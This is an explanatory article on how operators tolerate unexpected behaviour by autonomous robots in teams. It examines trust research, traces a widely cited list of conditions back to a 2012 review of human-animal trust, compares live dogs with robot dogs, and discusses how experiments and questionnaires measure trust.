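# Operator tolerance of unpredictable behaviour in human-robot teaming

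## What does it mean to tolerate a robot's unpredictable behaviour?

Operator tolerance of unpredictable behaviour is a person's willingness to keep accepting an autonomous robot, whether by using it or leaving it alone, after it does something the person did not expect. The subject belongs to human-robot interaction, a field that draws on engineering and psychology, and it matters most where a wrong decision can have serious consequences, such as in search and rescue, military operations and aviation. An operator is a person who directs, supervises or works beside a robot and can step in. A human-robot team consists of at least one person and one robot, sharing a task and depending on each other's actions. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies of people working with AI, points out that such teamwork takes more than dividing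 up the jobs. People and robots act in the same physical space, so they have to anticipate each other, and a surprise means that this anticipation has failed.

Suppose a robot is searching a fire-damaged building along a route its operator approved. Halfway down a corridor, it turns off through a side door. The operator is outside with a map and a patchy video feed, and several different explanations fit what the screen shows.

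When a robot takes an unexpected detour, it may have malfunctioned, which would be an error. Dust and smoke interfere with sensors, and *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* reports that dust in the sensors and unstable ground caused a rescue robot to fail at the Crandall Canyon mine collapse in 2007. But the detour is a justified deviation if the robot has detected a hole in the corridor floor that the camera does not show, and the operator would have ordered the same detour with the same information.

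A robot may also surprise its operator because their priorities differ, even when nothing has broken and nothing is hidden. Its software may give priority to covering many rooms quickly, while the operator wants one particular room searched because a neighbour heard a voice in it. Researchers call this a choice, though Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) caution in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* that a robot has no intentions of its own, so its "choices" carry out trade-offs its developers built in. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a similar case, in which a robot on a search or firefighting mission declines to change its priorities at once when a user asks. They expect a user working in another part of the site to start doubting the robot's integrity.

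Justified deviations happen in the field. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, ran 16 real search missions in which teams of robots looked for mannequins, ropes, drills and other objects. In some missions, the operators could only watch. One of these operators saw the robots take paths that seemed certain to leave them short of time. The robots still covered the course, and the operator said afterwards, "I think I predicted incorrectly."

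That operator was able to find out which explanation was true. In a live mission, the decision to let the robot carry on usually comes before anyone knows, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. This uncertainty also makes it harder to decide what the robot should do next. Research on repairing trust has concentrated on apologies, but *Explanations and trust* (2023) reasonably objects that an apology may not suit unexpected behaviour that was never an error.

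### Predictable behaviour and right behaviour

Predictability is how well the operator can foresee what the robot will do next, whether or not it is right. Reliability is how often the robot does its task correctly. Everyday speech runs the two together, but every combination is possible:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | The robot follows the planned corridor and reports the casualty at the end of it. | The robot stops at every glass door, because its laser scanner handles glass badly. |
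| Unpredictable | The robot leaves the corridor to avoid a hole in the floor that the operator cannot see. | The robot leaves a clear corridor because its software has registered a cloud of dust as a wall. |

Whether behaviour is predictable depends on the operator as much as on the robot. An operator who has watched the robot stop at two glass doors expects it to stop at the third, so the fault becomes predictable even though the robot has not changed. A choice of priorities is harder to place in the table because it is right by the developers' priorities and wrong by the operator's.

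Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, give predictability a formula. Take the path ξ that the robot completed and cut it into N steps. Let g be the robot's goal, s the situation, and p_H the probability that a human observer who knows both would have given to that path. Then

$$M_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{N}\log p_H(\xi \mid g, s)$$

A higher score means a closer match with what the observer expected. The formula does not measure whether the path was good, and Pagliarani and colleagues accept that predictable behaviour can still involve harmful contact.

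Averaging can hide a single surprise in a long path. If the observer gives every step a probability of 0.9, the score is about −0.11 however long the path is. If one step in a path of ten has a probability of 0.01 instead, the score falls to −0.56. In a path of a hundred, the same step lowers the score only to −0.15, close to that of a path with no surprise. Operators are unlikely to average like that. Pagliarani and colleagues themselves warn that one unexplained lunge may outweigh many uneventful trials, and they want evaluations to report rare behaviour as well.

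They also suggest using records of when people intervened to refine the estimate of what people expect. This is reasonable for designing a robot but misleading for studying tolerance. An operator who is surprised but lets the robot continue leaves no intervention in the record, and one who takes over just to save time appears to have been surprised. A study of tolerance therefore has to measure the surprise and the reaction separately.

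### Trust, reliance and tolerance

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to the robot's actions in an uncertain situation, in the expectation that it will help. The core of this definition comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people in workplaces. Mayer and his colleagues stressed that trust is more than predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they avoid reporting bad news.

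Reliance is the observable act of leaving a task to the robot. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on people and automated systems, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust an automated system and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

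Tolerance is mostly a matter of behaviour. It is what the operator does about the robot after it acts unexpectedly. An operator can tolerate a robot they distrust or refuse to tolerate one they trust.

An operator can tolerate a robot's behaviour without trusting the robot. Mayer and colleagues note that people will cooperate with someone they do not trust when they have no alternative. Similarly, a rescue team with only one robot outside a gas-filled mine will probably keep driving it after it has wandered off twice. An observer counting interventions would record a very tolerant operator, even though the operator might not trust the robot.

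It is just as ordinary for an operator to want to intervene without judging the robot untrustworthy. In the missions that Robinson and colleagues ran, one operator said that a robot was doing a reasonably good job of reaching its waypoint, but took over the controls because it was not going fast enough. Another partly blamed a stronger urge to intervene on a bad mood after a day of robot troubles.

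High stakes can have the same effect. Suppose an operator believes that one unexplained detour in a hundred is a fault. In an empty car park, a fault might scratch the robot's casing, so the operator lets it continue. Next to a casualty under an unstable slab, the operator has good reason to press the stop button, because a fault could kill and stopping takes only half a minute. The operator's opinion of the robot is the same in both places. In Mayer and colleagues' model, the level of trust and the perceived risk together determine whether a person takes the risk.

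One participant in *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* said that even a one per cent failure rate was "not acceptable". This sounds like a judgement about the stakes, but the same participant also said they did not trust anything electronic. Unlike in the example, it is hard to tell how much of the intolerance comes from the danger of mines and how much from a low opinion of machines.

### Three grounds for trusting a partner

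When an operator loses trust after a surprise, it helps to ask what kind of trust was lost. Mayer and colleagues name three grounds on which people trust a partner. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so an operator may trust a robot to map a building but not to lift a casualty. Benevolence is the partner's wish to do good to the person who trusts it. Integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable.

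Benevolence and integrity are awkward terms for a machine. The 1995 definition was meant for partners whom people perceive as acting with a will of their own, and it is debatable whether a search robot qualifies. Lee and See replace the three human terms with ones that suit automation better. Ability becomes performance, which covers what the system does and how well. Integrity becomes process, or whether the system's algorithms are appropriate to the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, which covers why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Kox and colleagues keep the human terms because, they argue, robots are gaining authority over decisions that affect people, though they grant that trust in a robot is fundamentally different from trust in a person.

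Their experiment is a good argument for keeping the grounds separate, whatever one calls them. It held the unpleasant surprise constant and varied only the reason for it. Forty-four students played scouts in a simulated military mission, each following a guide that could supposedly detect explosives. For half of them, the guide was a four-legged robot controlled by a hidden experimenter. In each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. The guide then said either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or that it had advised the quickest route because the team was losing time. Every student heard both explanations, in separate missions.

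Among the 22 students with the robot, average ratings of its ability fell from above 4 on a five-point scale to about 2.4 after the blast, then rose to 2.9 with either explanation. The explanations had opposite effects on ratings of its benevolence, which rose from 3.2 after the blast to 3.8 when the robot blamed its sensor, but fell from 3.3 to 2.7 when it honestly said it had chosen to save time.

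The result suggests that the operator outside the burnt building will care about more than the robot's competence, although a study of twenty-two students at a keyboard, in no danger, cannot show how a fire crew would react. A mistaken turn through the side door raises questions about what the robot can do, whereas a turn made to save time raises questions about whose interests it serves, which a better sensor would not resolve.

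### The cost of getting it wrong

Calibrated trust matches what the robot can do. Overtrust exceeds the robot's capabilities, while distrust, as Lee and See call it, falls short of them. Their examples of both date from before robots were common in teams. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so gave up part of the benefit. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

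Too little tolerance can damage equipment or put lives at risk, as well as waste a capable machine. An operator whom Robinson and colleagues interviewed recalled an earlier run in a cave, when the operators lost confidence in the robots' autonomy and took manual control. They made the robots roll over and damaged the hardware. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that a system that takes over an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground has saved 13 pilots since 2014. In a study of pilots' trust in automatic ground-collision avoidance, one pilot thought a single mistake would probably be enough for pilots to switch such a system off.

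Not intervening also carries risks. In one of the fully autonomous missions, a legged robot walked into a patch of grass and fell. The operator, who was not allowed to intervene, would have steered it away but was not sure that this would have prevented the fall. Across the missions, teams whose operators could intervene found more objects than the robots did alone and went longer between safety incidents. Operators therefore need to tolerate harmless surprises and stop dangerous ones, often with only a few seconds of video to tell them apart.

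### What influences an operator's trust

Researchers usually sort the factors that affect trust into three groups, following *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011). Human factors include training, past experience, workload, personality and self-confidence. Robot factors cover performance, such as reliability, predictability and false alarms, and attributes such as appearance and personality. Environmental factors include the type of task, the make-up of the team, communication and risk.

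In the meta-analysis, the robot's performance and attributes had the strongest influence on trust, the environment mattered less, and human factors seemed to matter least. *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, a recent survey, still presents the ranking in that order. The low ranking of human factors is somewhat doubtful. Billings, Schaefer and colleagues (2012), several of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, concede in *Human-Animal Trust as an Analog for Human-Robot Trust* that very few studies had examined human factors. A weak effect in so few studies is poor evidence that training or experience makes no difference.

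The ranking also concerns trust, and an operator can have either trust or tolerance without the other. It only suggests factors that might affect tolerance. Predictability is one of them, as an aspect of performance, so a surprise should by itself reduce trust in the robot somewhat. The open question is what can make up for that loss. The answer that circulates is a list of five conditions from all three groups, which Hobbs and Li attribute to the 2012 review of trust in animals.

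## Where does the list of conditions for tolerance come from, and what do animals have to do with it?

The list comes from a single sentence in Hobbs and Li's long primer on AI in aerospace. They wrote that operators were more likely to accept unpredictable behaviour if the robot was occasionally friendly to people, its errors were not severe, the operator had trained with it, it was "cute" in behaviour or design, and the setting was not threatening. The only source they give is a review of trust in animals that Billings and colleagues wrote for the US Army Research Laboratory. Billings and colleagues ran no experiment with robot operators, although the past tense in Hobbs and Li's sentence makes the list read like the result of one.

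### How the 2012 review worked

Research on trust in robots was scarce in 2012, so Billings and colleagues worried that their three groups of factors might be incomplete. They looked to a similar relationship to fill the gaps. The relationship between people and animals seemed a good candidate because people also use animals to extend their abilities, and choose them for a role according to what they can do. For example, people ride horses rather than cheetahs.

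Billings and colleagues also found little literature on trusting animals. They searched the Web of Science database, Google and Google Scholar for the words "human", "animal" and "trust", with "dog", "dependence" and "reliance" as extra terms. They got 166 articles, most of them irrelevant. Some were about trusts that fund research, some about animal testing or farming, and some about the trust animals have in each other. After checking the reference lists of the rest, Billings and colleagues had 21 articles and one book chapter, published between 1994 and 2010.

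Most of these 22 works are about pets or horses. Billings and colleagues class ten of them as theoretical, including essays on the evolution of morality and on animals in fiction. The other twelve include surveys of pet owners, interviews with dog-sled drivers, fieldwork with police dog handlers and one scientist's account of getting to know wild baboons. The appendix labels only three as experiments. One tested whether a therapy dog improved treatment for substance abuse, and the other two compared a live dog with Sony's robot dog, AIBO.

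With so little to measure, Billings and colleagues could not calculate how strongly each factor affects trust, as they had in the 2011 meta-analysis. They read the works, noted what each one connected with trust, and sorted the results into the same three groups:

- **Human factors:** past experience, training, and awareness of the situation.
- **Animal factors:** behaviour, predictability, performance, physical closeness, and the human traits that people see in the animal.
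- **Environmental factors:** communication, and the level of uncertainty or risk.

One writer's mention was enough to put a factor on this list. Billings and colleagues acknowledge that trust was often a side issue in the works they collected and that much of the evidence was theoretical or anecdotal. They also label some of the links they draw between animals and robots as conjecture, such as the idea that a robot's failure rate corresponds to how often an animal falls back on instinct.

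Using the review as Hobbs and Li did has a more basic problem. The review is about what makes people trust an animal, but an operator can tolerate a robot without trusting it. Predictability is also one of the factors that Billings and colleagues connect with greater trust, so the review is an odd source of reasons to accept unpredictable behaviour.

### Checking the five conditions

Training has the best support. Billings and colleagues report that people who spend more time training with their horses trust and understand them more. They also describe the work of making service dogs predictable and teaching handlers to read them. One question they recommend for future research is whether any of this applies to robots.

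Even for horses, it is unclear what the training does. Daily contact with an animal helps the owner predict its reactions, so training may make surprises rarer without making an operator more tolerant of them. Long experience can also make people accept too much. Billings and colleagues cite Tilikum, a killer whale that killed its trainer in 2010, as a warning that even daily contact does not make an animal fully predictable.

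The support for cuteness as a condition for tolerance is one sentence, which cites a study of horse riders. According to that sentence, people breed some cats and dogs for "cute" traits, which create instant bonds that offer unconditional love and trust. The sentence doesn't mention mistakes, and it is unclear whose love it means. The appendix summarises the same study as finding that pet owners believe their pets love *them* unconditionally, whereas horse owners have to earn the horse's trust. The preceding sentence is more of a warning that people judge an animal's character by its appearance, whether or not the appearance matches what the animal can do. A cute robot could win trust in the same way and then fail to meet people's expectations.

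The review contains no evidence for occasional friendliness. The most relevant passages cover physical closeness, which comforts pet owners, and communication, which helps a handler understand a dog. But how friendly a dog is does not determine how easy it is to understand.

Billings and colleagues also did not compare mild errors with severe ones. They write that people forgive human errors, and "perhaps animal errors as well", more readily than machine errors, but they offer no evidence for the part about animals. They also mention a study in which owners of Roomba robot vacuum cleaners did not expect perfect work and tidied the floor to help. Hobbs and Li discuss the same study just before their list, and attribute the owners' tolerance partly to the Roomba's nonthreatening nature. Some of the list may therefore be based more on robot vacuum cleaners than on animals, although Hobbs and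 Li do not cite the study for it.

The condition about danger looks like a misreading of Billings and colleagues, who say that trust matters most where uncertainty and risk are high, and less in situations that are nonthreatening and predictable. Their claim is about how much trust matters, and it leaves open how much unpredictable behaviour an operator will tolerate in either kind of situation.

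One of the review's own examples suggests the opposite. A sled driver caught in a storm in a remote area may have to rely entirely on the dogs' decisions. The danger then makes the driver accept more from the dogs, because there is no alternative. The general statement about risk comes from a 2005 conference paper on adaptive automation, not from research on animals. Billings and colleagues cite that paper, but it is not among their 22 works. They applied an idea about machines to animals, and Hobbs and Li then applied it to robots again and presented it as a finding about operators.

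The five conditions may still be true. Several are common sense, and experiments with robots can test them. But the source Hobbs and Li cite gives no reason to treat them as established.

### Why compare robots with animals?

The comparison with animals deserves more credit than the list of conditions. Phillips, Ososky and colleagues (2012) proposed it in *Human-Animal Teams As An Analog For Future Human-Robot Teams*, in the same year as the army review. Military researchers wanted robots to become teammates that act with limited supervision, and Phillips and colleagues thought working animals could indicate what such robots would be able to do in the near future. Designers could then develop the robots and the training for their human partners together.

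In *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming*, Lum (2023) argues that people may be less frustrated when an animal fails to do what they wanted because they do not credit animals with human intelligence. Most people have also spent far more time with animals than with robots, and so have a better idea of an animal's limits. If a robot reminded them of an animal, they could apply expectations they already have. By contrast, Billings and colleagues report that people tend to expect too much of unfamiliar machines. Lum's argument is plausible, but she did not test it in an experiment.

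Billings and colleagues give a good example of such expectations when they discuss riding. A rider must trust the horse to carry them safely while knowing that it may "act like a horse" and shy or gallop off when something frightens it. However well people train the horse, they still mistrust it somewhat.

This is probably the most useful idea in the review for understanding tolerance, and it is missing from the list. The rider tolerates the shying because it is familiar horse behaviour, even though each incident is a surprise, and not because the horse has earned enough trust. Similarly, an operator who knows that a search robot sometimes mistakes dust for a wall could not have foreseen that it would turn away from a particular clear corridor, but can readily explain the turn and has some idea of what to do.

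Billings and colleagues point out that trusting an animal also involves trusting oneself to interpret its behaviour. This applies well to an operator outside a burning building with a patchy video feed. When the robot goes through an unplanned door, the operator may doubt the robot or their own reading of what it is doing. A better robot would help with the first doubt, but the second calls for practice in watching that robot work.

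Guide dogs show how such practice can work. *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* (Cohen, Grimm and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which the blind person checks for a wall, stair or other obstacle when the dog stops without an obvious reason. The person does not have to decide whether the dog is reliable before responding, because the stop already has an agreed meaning. An operator could have a similar rule for a robot's unplanned detours, such as pausing the robot and checking one particular sensor.

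Some guide dogs become more prone to pulling, and Cohen and colleagues note that the dogs' handlers learn to expect this and counter it. The handlers accept that their dogs have the habit but don't let them pull.

Cohen and colleagues also describe a difference in how people get to know animals and machines. In security screening, dog handlers often work only with particular dogs, partly for reasons of trust and reliability, while X-ray operators move between machines and rely on their general knowledge of the technology. Robots could fit either pattern. Billings and colleagues mention soldiers who insisted on getting the same bomb-disposal robot back after a repair, as a handler might with a dog. But two robots with identical software should have the same quirks, so what an operator learns from one would apply to the other.

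*Reimagining Trustworthy Robot Fleets with Animal Analogies* describes trust in groups of robots as fragile, because people may stop interacting with all the robots if one is less reliable than the rest. It proposes learning from people who work with whole systems of animals, who have to think about both the individual and the group.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A horse bolts because it is afraid. Billings and colleagues acknowledge that animals have an instinct for self-preservation that can override their training, whereas robots lack this instinct and act on their designers' intentions. Riders also feel fear, so they can look around for whatever frightened the horse. When a robot swerves because its laser scanner has misread a glass door, the operator has no similar experience to draw on.

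The difference also affects what the operator can reasonably demand. Nobody designed the horse to shy, and its owner can reduce the habit but can't issue a fix. A robot's odd behaviour comes from its developers' choices, and they may be able to change it. An operator might therefore accept a robot's fault for a week but resent it after a year, while patience with an animal's nature does not have the same time limit.

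Reliability means something different for machines than for animals. Cohen and colleagues take a machine's reliability to mean doing the task without breaking, while an animal's also includes sticking to its training and obeying commands. Suppose a robot leaves its approved route to avoid a hole that the operator cannot see. It has done its task well as a machine, but an operator who thinks of it as a trained dog might see disobedience.

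Lum bases part of the comparison on the claim that neither animals nor robots can communicate in natural language, but this no longer describes robots well. Cohen and colleagues themselves suggest giving a guide dog's owner a camera and a vision system that says aloud why the dog has stopped, which the dog cannot do. People do not blame a dog for being unable to explain itself, but they might well blame a robot, since somebody could have designed it to explain.

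Relationships with animals are also more social and emotional than those with robots, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to their evolutionary origin. These emotions are not always positive. *Do Looks Matter?* (2025) surveyed sighted, blind and visually impaired people about designs for a robotic guide dog. Among the 24 sighted participants who feared or disliked dogs, 37.5 per cent said they would be more comfortable with a robot dog than a real one. If someone expects dogs to bite, reminding them of dogs will not make them more patient with a robot.

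As the comparison spread, it shifted from working partners to companions. Krueger, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Human–dog relationships as a working framework for exploring human–robot attachment*, recommend the dog as a model for social robots. Robots that look almost human can repel people, an effect known as the uncanny valley. A robot modelled on a dog avoids this, and needs only the simpler social skills that people already find appealing in dogs. These are sensible reasons to make a companion robot dog-like, but they don't help a fire crew decide whether to let a robot choose its own route, since the crew could be fond of the robot and still want to steer it.

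Researchers did not quickly test the comparison on teams, either. Four years after the first proposals, Kapalo, Phillips and Fiore (2016), in *The Application And Extension Of The Human-Animal Team Model*, were still recommending ways to investigate it empirically.

### Live dogs and robot dogs

The most direct evidence comes from studies that let people interact with both a real dog and a robotic one. One of these is *Go, dog, go* (Pepe and colleagues, 2008), which is among the three experiments in the army review. Twenty-nine adults guided a Boston terrier or an AIBO through a maze. What they said and the mood they reported did not differ between the two, but they spoke to the real dog in a higher voice and rated it as significantly more trustworthy.

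The army review's most relevant result for the comparison is the trust rating, which appears only in the appendix. It shows that people can talk to a robot dog just as they talk to a live one and still trust the robot less.

Children show a similar mixture. In an experiment also covered in the army review, Melson and colleagues introduced 72 children aged 7 to 15 to an Australian shepherd and an AIBO. The Psychologist reported that most described both as having thoughts and feelings, and that they were no more likely to approve of hitting the robot than of hitting the dog. But they spent more time in physical contact with the dog.

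Ribi and colleagues studied younger children, aged 3 to 6, over a series of visits. The children started contact with AIBO more often than with a live dog, but this may be a poor measure of preference, since Krueger and colleagues note that the dog approached the children more often than AIBO did. More children refused contact with the robot (30.5 per cent) than with the dog (18.2 per cent), according to *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted* therapy. The study had only 14 children, so this difference is weak evidence of a general pattern.

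People do not always respond better to a live animal than to a robot. Krueger and colleagues describe an experiment by Sinatra and colleagues in which 111 adults met a dog, a cat, an AIBO or a robot made of Lego. People thought the dog was the most competent and talked to it more, but they often rated and addressed the cat much as they did AIBO. This makes it hard to generalise about trust in "animals". What people expect from a dog may depend on the long history of dogs working with humans. If so, a horse or a cat would be a different model for a robot.

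In a newer study, *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots*, Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) gave people more time to form a bond. Nineteen female students had three sessions a week of petting, play and commands with a Labrador for one month and an AIBO for another, in random order. They chose their robot's name, gender, eye colour and collar. The students rated their attachment at the end of each month and gave urine samples at several sessions to measure oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding.

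The students were more attached to the dogs than to the robots by about one standard deviation, although the effect was not significant in a fuller statistical model of the same ratings. Oxytocin changed differently over the month with each partner, tending to rise during sessions with the dogs and fall during sessions with the robots. But none of the direct comparisons at the beginning, middle or end reached statistical significance, and the last included only eight women. In 79 per cent of the questionnaires, students answered that even a nice companion robot could not be as good as a dog.

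The students' reasons are more relevant to tolerance than the hormone levels. They named free will as an advantage of dogs, and one complained that with a robot "the human is mainly controlling" it. People who value a dog's will of its own may see an ignored command as a sign of character, but may think a robot that ignores the same command is broken. Klumpe and colleagues did not test this, since they measured bonding and not reactions to mistakes.

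A dog's advantage may also depend on what researchers measure. *Neuromechanisms and subjective experiences during human-dog interactions*, a randomised trial, compared a real dog with a replica dog and a plant. Healthy adults reported better moods and more interest after being with the real dog, but a measure of brain activity linked to motivation did not differ.

The implications of these results depend on why people are patient with animals. If patience comes from affection, a robot dog that inspires less attachment should get less patience, however well its designers copy a dog. If it comes from low expectations, as Lum suggests, the weaker attachment may not matter, and people only need to know that the robot has limits. The evidence on expectations is mixed. In *Designing Man's New Best Friend*, people praised an AIBO more when researchers introduced it as a puppy that still needed to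 develop, but Krueger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adults were less positive about a "puppy" than about a robot.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to have a dog and a robot make the same mistake and record whether the person lets each of them carry on. Existing studies are poorly suited to this. Krueger and colleagues criticise them for using small samples and relying mostly on a single meeting. They also object that few studies tracked how the robot's actions differed from the dog's, so people may have been responding to those differences rather than to whether they were with a dog or a robot. Kerepesi and colleagues, for example, found that people broke off patterns of play more often with AIBO than with a live puppy. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the robot's slower movement, in which case people might also have broken off play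 more often with a slow puppy.

Krueger and colleagues would rather compare AIBOs that behave differently than keep comparing AIBO with a dog. This is the better approach for studying tolerance, because an experimenter can make one robot ignore a command and another obey it while keeping everything else the same, which is very hard to do with dogs.

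## How do experiments measure tolerance?

When an experiment compares a robot that obeys a command with one that ignores it, the most direct measure of tolerance would be whether people keep working with the robot. Most researchers instead ask people how much they trust it, which is easier but measures an attitude rather than behaviour.

### The usual experiment

In a typical experiment, a person and a robot share a task, the robot fails at a planned moment, and the researchers measure trust before and after. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 30 students and a four-legged robot with an arm. The students built a small wall from foam bricks and sent the robot to fetch missing bricks. In another task, the robot counted the bricks left in storage. The students rated their trust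 after reading about the robot, after it succeeded, after a scripted failure, and after it showed a sad face and apologised. They also said whether they would give it a similar task again, which comes close to measuring tolerance.

In the fetching task, average trust began at 65.3 out of 100, rose to 76.5 after the success, fell to 57.0 after the failure and recovered to 65.6 after the apology. Naderi and colleagues call this a 44 per cent repair, because trust regained 8.6 of the 19.5 points lost. Comparing only the first and last ratings would have missed the effect of the failure. But every student received the apology, so it is unclear how much trust would have returned without one.

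Researchers nearly always create the surprise in these experiments by making the robot fail. In their original plan for *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) even used "unexpected behaviors" for what they later called failures. This is a problem for research on unpredictability because trust may fall due to either the surprise or the bad result. To separate the two, an experiment also needs a robot that surprises people and turns out to be right, such as a search robot that leaves a corridor to avoid a hole.

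Participants may also disagree with the experimenter about what counts as a failure. When Violette and colleagues showed a robot throwing away a reusable thermos instead of a plastic bottle, 42 per cent of viewers took it for a success. The researchers found this out only by asking viewers what had happened.

### Live robots, hidden operators and videos

Experiments with a live, autonomous robot come closest to what a real operator faces. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) left each participant alone in a room with Misty-II, a small social robot, to work out which of 24 suspects had taken a missing laboratory robot. Misty could answer only yes-or-no questions about the culprit. Participants trusted Misty more when it offered help and encouragement unprompted, but this advantage shrank when spoken communication broke down, an effect that a scripted conversation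 would have hidden. However, researchers have less control over what each participant experiences with an autonomous robot. Heron and Lau also lost some participants before the sessions, so they could not assign people to the two versions of Misty entirely at random.

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe to be autonomous. This lets the experimenter give everyone nearly the same surprise at the same point in the task. Heron and Lau object that the method removes the misheard words and delays that people have to put up with in real robots. The robot can still malfunction, however. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), the same person controlled a humanoid for all 24 participants, but the researchers had to exclude ten of them because the robot malfunctioned.

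Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, worry that when a hidden operator controls the robot, participants may leave with an inflated idea of what robots can do. Researchers do not always correct this impression. It could also distort the results, since a mistake may be more surprising from a robot that seems very capable than from one that seems clumsy.

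Simulations make it practical to repeat an event many times. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) used data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. Simulations can also have real consequences for participants. *Trust* (Law and Scheutz, 2019), a survey of 33 experiments, describes a driving simulator in which participants received a small electric shock if their autonomous car crashed.

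Videos reach more people than live experiments and show everyone the same thing. Violette and colleagues had 326 people watch a robot arm try to put a bottle in a bin. A person was secretly steering the arm, so this was also a Wizard-of-Oz study. Viewers can judge whether a robot will succeed next time, but they cannot take the controls or step out of its way. Videos and written stories are therefore better for studying first impressions than when an operator intervenes.

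### Questionnaires

Three questionnaires show how differently researchers understand trust. Yagoda and Gillan published the *Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Trust Scale* in 2012, and Schaefer published another questionnaire in 2016. Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, now in its second version, has 20 items, which *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists in full.

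| Questionnaire | How people answer | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Yagoda and Gillan | Agree or disagree, with "N/A" as an option | "The navigation capabilities are consistent"; "Team planning is dependable" |
| Schaefer | Percentage of the time, from 0 to 100 | "Predictable"; "Friendly"; "Act consistently"; "Have errors" |
| Malle and Ullman | How far each word describes the robot, with "Does Not Fit" as an option | "predictable"; "skilled"; "candid"; "kind" |

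Yagoda and Gillan's questionnaire covers the whole operation, including the supervisor, the radio signal and the physical environment. This suits a rescue team, which depends on all of these. But if the total score falls after a robot turns through the wrong door, the operator may have lost confidence in the robot, the video link or the team's planning. One item is about whether the person's own knowledge of the system is reliable, so a study that used the total score to test whether experience increases trust would partly measure experience twice. According to the HRI Scale Database (2024), an online catalogue of questionnaires, the original paper did not report whether the items gave consistent results.

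Schaefer's scale has a similar problem with predictability. Both the full 40-item version and the 14-item short version include "Predictable" and "Act consistently". Suppose someone gives a robot 80 on every item of the short version, after reversing the negative ones. The robot then behaves erratically, and the person lowers only those two ratings, to 30. The average falls from 80 to about 73. A researcher could report that unpredictability reduces trust by seven points, even though the person has only reported, on two items, that the robot is unpredictable.

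The same thing can happen with friendliness. Naderi and colleagues used the short version and grouped items such as "friendly" and "supportive" as warmth. After the apology in the fetching task, warmth returned to the high 70s, while competence and consistency recovered only to the low 60s. Part of the repaired trust they report therefore reflects that people found an apologetic robot friendly and communicative. An operator deciding whether to let the robot continue might care much more about its competence and consistency.

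Whether this is a flaw depends on what trust means. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) entry notes that Schaefer's paper does not define the term. If friendliness is part of trust, it belongs on the scale. But then the claim that people trust friendly robots more is partly true by definition, and a study has to show separately that friendliness changes what people do.

Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, score different kinds of trust separately. They derived the categories by having 92 people sort 41 words into groups of their own choosing. The resulting scale has four words for each of five qualities: reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent. "Predictable" counts towards reliability, for example, and "kind" towards benevolence. Separate scores let a researcher who makes a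 robot kinder check whether people also consider it more competent.

In practice, the five scores overlap. Malle and Ullman report that they often correlate above 0.5, and that statistical analysis usually finds only two groups, performance and morality. This may be because people who like a robot rate it well on everything.

Some people also think the moral items on trust questionnaires don't apply to robots. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) told participants about a robot that wandered into an unrelated room and spun around twice while guiding them to a meeting. Later in the story, during a fire, it led them away from an exit sign. Of the participants who rated the robot's sincerity and ethics, almost half said that "principled" did not apply to robots in general. Without that option, they would have had to give a number, and a low one would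 have looked like distrust. The proportions changed in a follow-up study with a humanoid robot that played a game.

*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) raises a further doubt about both Schaefer's scale and Malle and Ullman's, because neither was validated with people working with a real robot. In the validation of Malle and Ullman's scale, participants read a sentence about a robot's behaviour, rated their trust, and rated it again after learning something new. Ratings made this way may not mean the same as those of someone standing next to the machine.

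### What people do

Taking over the controls is the clearest sign that an operator no longer tolerates a robot's behaviour. In the driving simulator that Law and Scheutz describe, participants who expected a shock took over more often and said they did so because they did not trust the car. Asking them why was important because people also take over for other reasons, such as impatience with a slow robot.

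Operators who let a robot carry on may still check on it constantly. This is easiest to detect when checking interrupts another task. The participants in Guo and Yang's data had to fly drones and look for threats in the drones' images, but could open only one display at a time. Anyone who doubted the drones' threat alerts had to stop flying to check the images.

The time before an operator's next command is harder to interpret. A long pause may mean the operator is content to leave the robot alone, or is watching the screen and wondering what it is doing. A quick command may be routine or an attempt to stop the robot. This measure is useful mainly when researchers also record what the operator was looking at and which command came next.

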